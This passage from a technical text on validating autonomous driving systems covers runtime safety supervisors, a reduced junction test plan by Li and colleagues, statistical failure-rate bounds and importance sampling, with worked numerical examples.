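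For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the set contains all states in which the braking distance is no longer than the distance to the obstacle. Suppose that the car can brake at 5 m/s² and is travelling at 20 m/s, 43 m from the obstacle, and that the learned controller keeps asking to accelerate at 2 m/s². The supervisor checks what would happen in each step of 0.1 seconds:

| Step | Speed after accelerating | Distance left | Braking distance | Supervisor |
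|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 m/s | 41.0 m | 40.8 m | accepts the command |
| 2 | 20.4 m/s | 39.0 m | 41.6 m | brakes instead |

The car brakes fully from 20.2 m/s and stops about 20 cm from the obstacle. The safety proof covers every learned controller, including one that is neither monotone nor deterministic, because the proof depends only on the supervisor and the car.

The idea resembles the simplex architecture, in which a simple controller with a certified safe range takes over only when the main controller threatens safety. Testers can then focus safety tests on the supervisor and test the learned controller mainly for comfort and progress. A bad learned controller would still make the supervisor intervene too often, which could annoy passengers and surprise drivers behind.

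Testers still need to check the supervisor's assumptions. If a wet road reduces the car's braking to 4 m/s², the car in the example hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. It can also hit the obstacle if the sensors overestimate the distance or the brakes respond late. If the supervisor relies on the same camera network as the learned controller, neither will detect a pedestrian the network misses. Testers also have to check the handover, for instance whether full braking is safe when the car is halfway through a turn.

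Chou and colleagues also use the invariant set to choose tests. States on its edge are the hardest ones from which a controller can still stay safe, so a failure there was avoidable. They test cruise control and lane-keeping controllers, including an open-source driving package from Comma AI. The method needs a vehicle model simple enough for the set to be computed. If the computed set is smaller than the true one, testers can't tell whether failures from some states outside it were avoidable.

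Supervisors are harder to design for complete driving systems, where safety depends on what other road users do. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, observe a trend towards such checks during operation, because designers can't foresee every risk. They recommend combining learned components with conventional ones, for example by using networks to perceive the surroundings and a model-based program to make decisions. They still regard simulation and testing as the only realistic way to validate the whole system.

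### A reduced test plan

Li and colleagues calculate how much testing engineers could save if they designed driving systems with testing in mind. Each of their tests at a junction or merge has four quantities, namely the ego vehicle's speed v_e and the distances x_e, x_a and x_f of the ego, arriving and front vehicles from the conflict point. With ten values for each, the full grid has 10,000 tests. The table applies their plan to this grid:

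| Property of the driving system | What testers can leave out | Tests left |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | all starting distances x_e except the longest, since the car passes through the others on its way | 1,000 |
| Rationality | all pairs of x_a and x_f except the hardest feasible one | 10 |
| Acceleration and braking that are monotone in speed | speeds between the ten tested ones | 10 |

In practice, testers need a few more tests for each speed to search around the calculated corner, as well as separate tests of waiting. The plan would still reduce a day of simulation to minutes.

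The last step uses the earlier formulas for the hardest feasible test. Suppose that the ego vehicle starts 12 m from the conflict point, as in the earlier junction example, and that testers try 5 m/s and 8 m/s:

| Starting speed | Shortest x_a | Shortest x_f |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 26.6 m | 7.3 m |
| 6.5 m/s | 22.5 m | 9.0 m |
| 8 m/s | 19.4 m | 11.2 m |

The minimum x_a falls with speed and the minimum x_f rises, so going first is possible at any speed between 5 and 8 m/s if x_a is at least 26.6 m (the minimum at 5 m/s) and x_f is at least 11.2 m (the minimum at 8 m/s). This leaves out some feasible cases, such as x_a = 23 m with x_f = 10 m at 6.5 m/s. Testing more speeds makes the omitted region smaller. Li and colleagues measure coverage as the share of feasible cases that the plan includes, which testers can calculate before running any tests.

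They also claim that passing the hardest tests at two speeds implies passing the hardest test at every speed in between. Their derivation doesn't support this, because at 6.5 m/s the hardest test has the arriving vehicle at 22.5 m, closer than the 26.6 m that the two tests cover.

The derivation also shows only that a safe way to go first exists at the speeds in between. Rationality does not guarantee that the system will take it, because the criticality order compares only cases in which the ego vehicle starts from the same position and speed. Testers therefore also have to assume that a system which goes first at 5 and 8 m/s does so in a similar way at 6.5 m/s. Using a single corner for each speed still misses cases that require moderate acceleration.

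Li and colleagues tested eight driving systems, and none qualifies for the plan because all eight failed the determinacy check for acceleration. Determinacy looks like the easier property to fix, using the transition functions and fuller test states described earlier.

Rationality is harder to guarantee. Li and colleagues think this is possible for conventional designs, at least in theory, but find it "difficult to imagine" how anyone could do it for end-to-end systems. They conclude that developers have no realistic alternative to designing for both properties.

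Monotone networks weaken this objection only for systems that first convert images into distances and speeds, and even there a monotone rule can make the vehicle go too early. Supervisors are a stronger counterargument, because they can guarantee certain kinds of safety without rationality. However, a supervisor that has to judge when to go first at a junction needs reliable perception and a prediction of other vehicles' movements, so it faces much of the same problem as the driving system it supervises.

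Developers could also train an end-to-end system on sequences of ordered test cases and penalize it for failing a case easier than one it passes. This might make anomalies rarer but, like the penalties for monotone networks, it would not guarantee that none remain.

### Bounding the failure rate without structure

Statistical testing requires neither rationality nor determinacy. By the earlier rule, n trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n, so showing that a system meets Li and colleagues' target would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need 3.4 years to drive that many hours.

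Each failure during the test increases the number of hours required. After one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires about 470 million hours. After two failures, it requires 630 million. At 99% confidence, even a failure-free test requires 460 million hours.

Simulation can supply more hours of driving than a fleet can, but most of those hours are uneventful. To estimate a very low failure rate, testers can use importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving and gives each of those results a smaller weight to account for their rarity.

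If a case x occurs with probability p(x) on the road and testers select it with probability q(x), they estimate the failure rate as

(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose that one encounter in a million involves another car cutting in dangerously close, and that a driving system crashes in 1% of these cases and in no others. It then crashes once in 100 million encounters, so ordinary random tests would be hopelessly slow. Testers instead run 2,000 tests, half of them with a dangerous cut-in, and see ten crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths. The estimate is 10 × 0.000002/2,000 = 10⁻⁸, which is correct. With only ten crashes, the statistical error is still about 30%.

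The calculation assumes that testers know how often each case occurs. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common as assumed, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the error. Testers have the least data on rare combinations of events, which matter most here.

Another assumption is that the tests include enough of every kind of case in which the system can fail. The 1,000 ordinary encounters in the example ended without a crash, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the system crashes in at most about 0.3% of ordinary encounters. If it crashed in one in 100,000, the tests would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, even though the true crash rate would be about 1,000 times the estimate.

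Testers who concentrate on hard cases are again assuming that the system handles the easy ones. This approach can miss failures like Transfuser's crashes with the parked vehicle at 440 m. Testers can reduce the risk by reserving a large share of the tests for ordinary driving, but this makes testing less efficient.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) trained simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations at selected moments and corrected the results with importance weights. It tested a real automated car among these simulated vehicles on a test track and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary driving. At those rates, a test that needs 300 million hours of ordinary driving would take between 3,000 and 300,000 hours. The estimated failure rate would still depend on how accurately the simulated traffic reproduces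 the frequency of dangerous behaviour on real roads.
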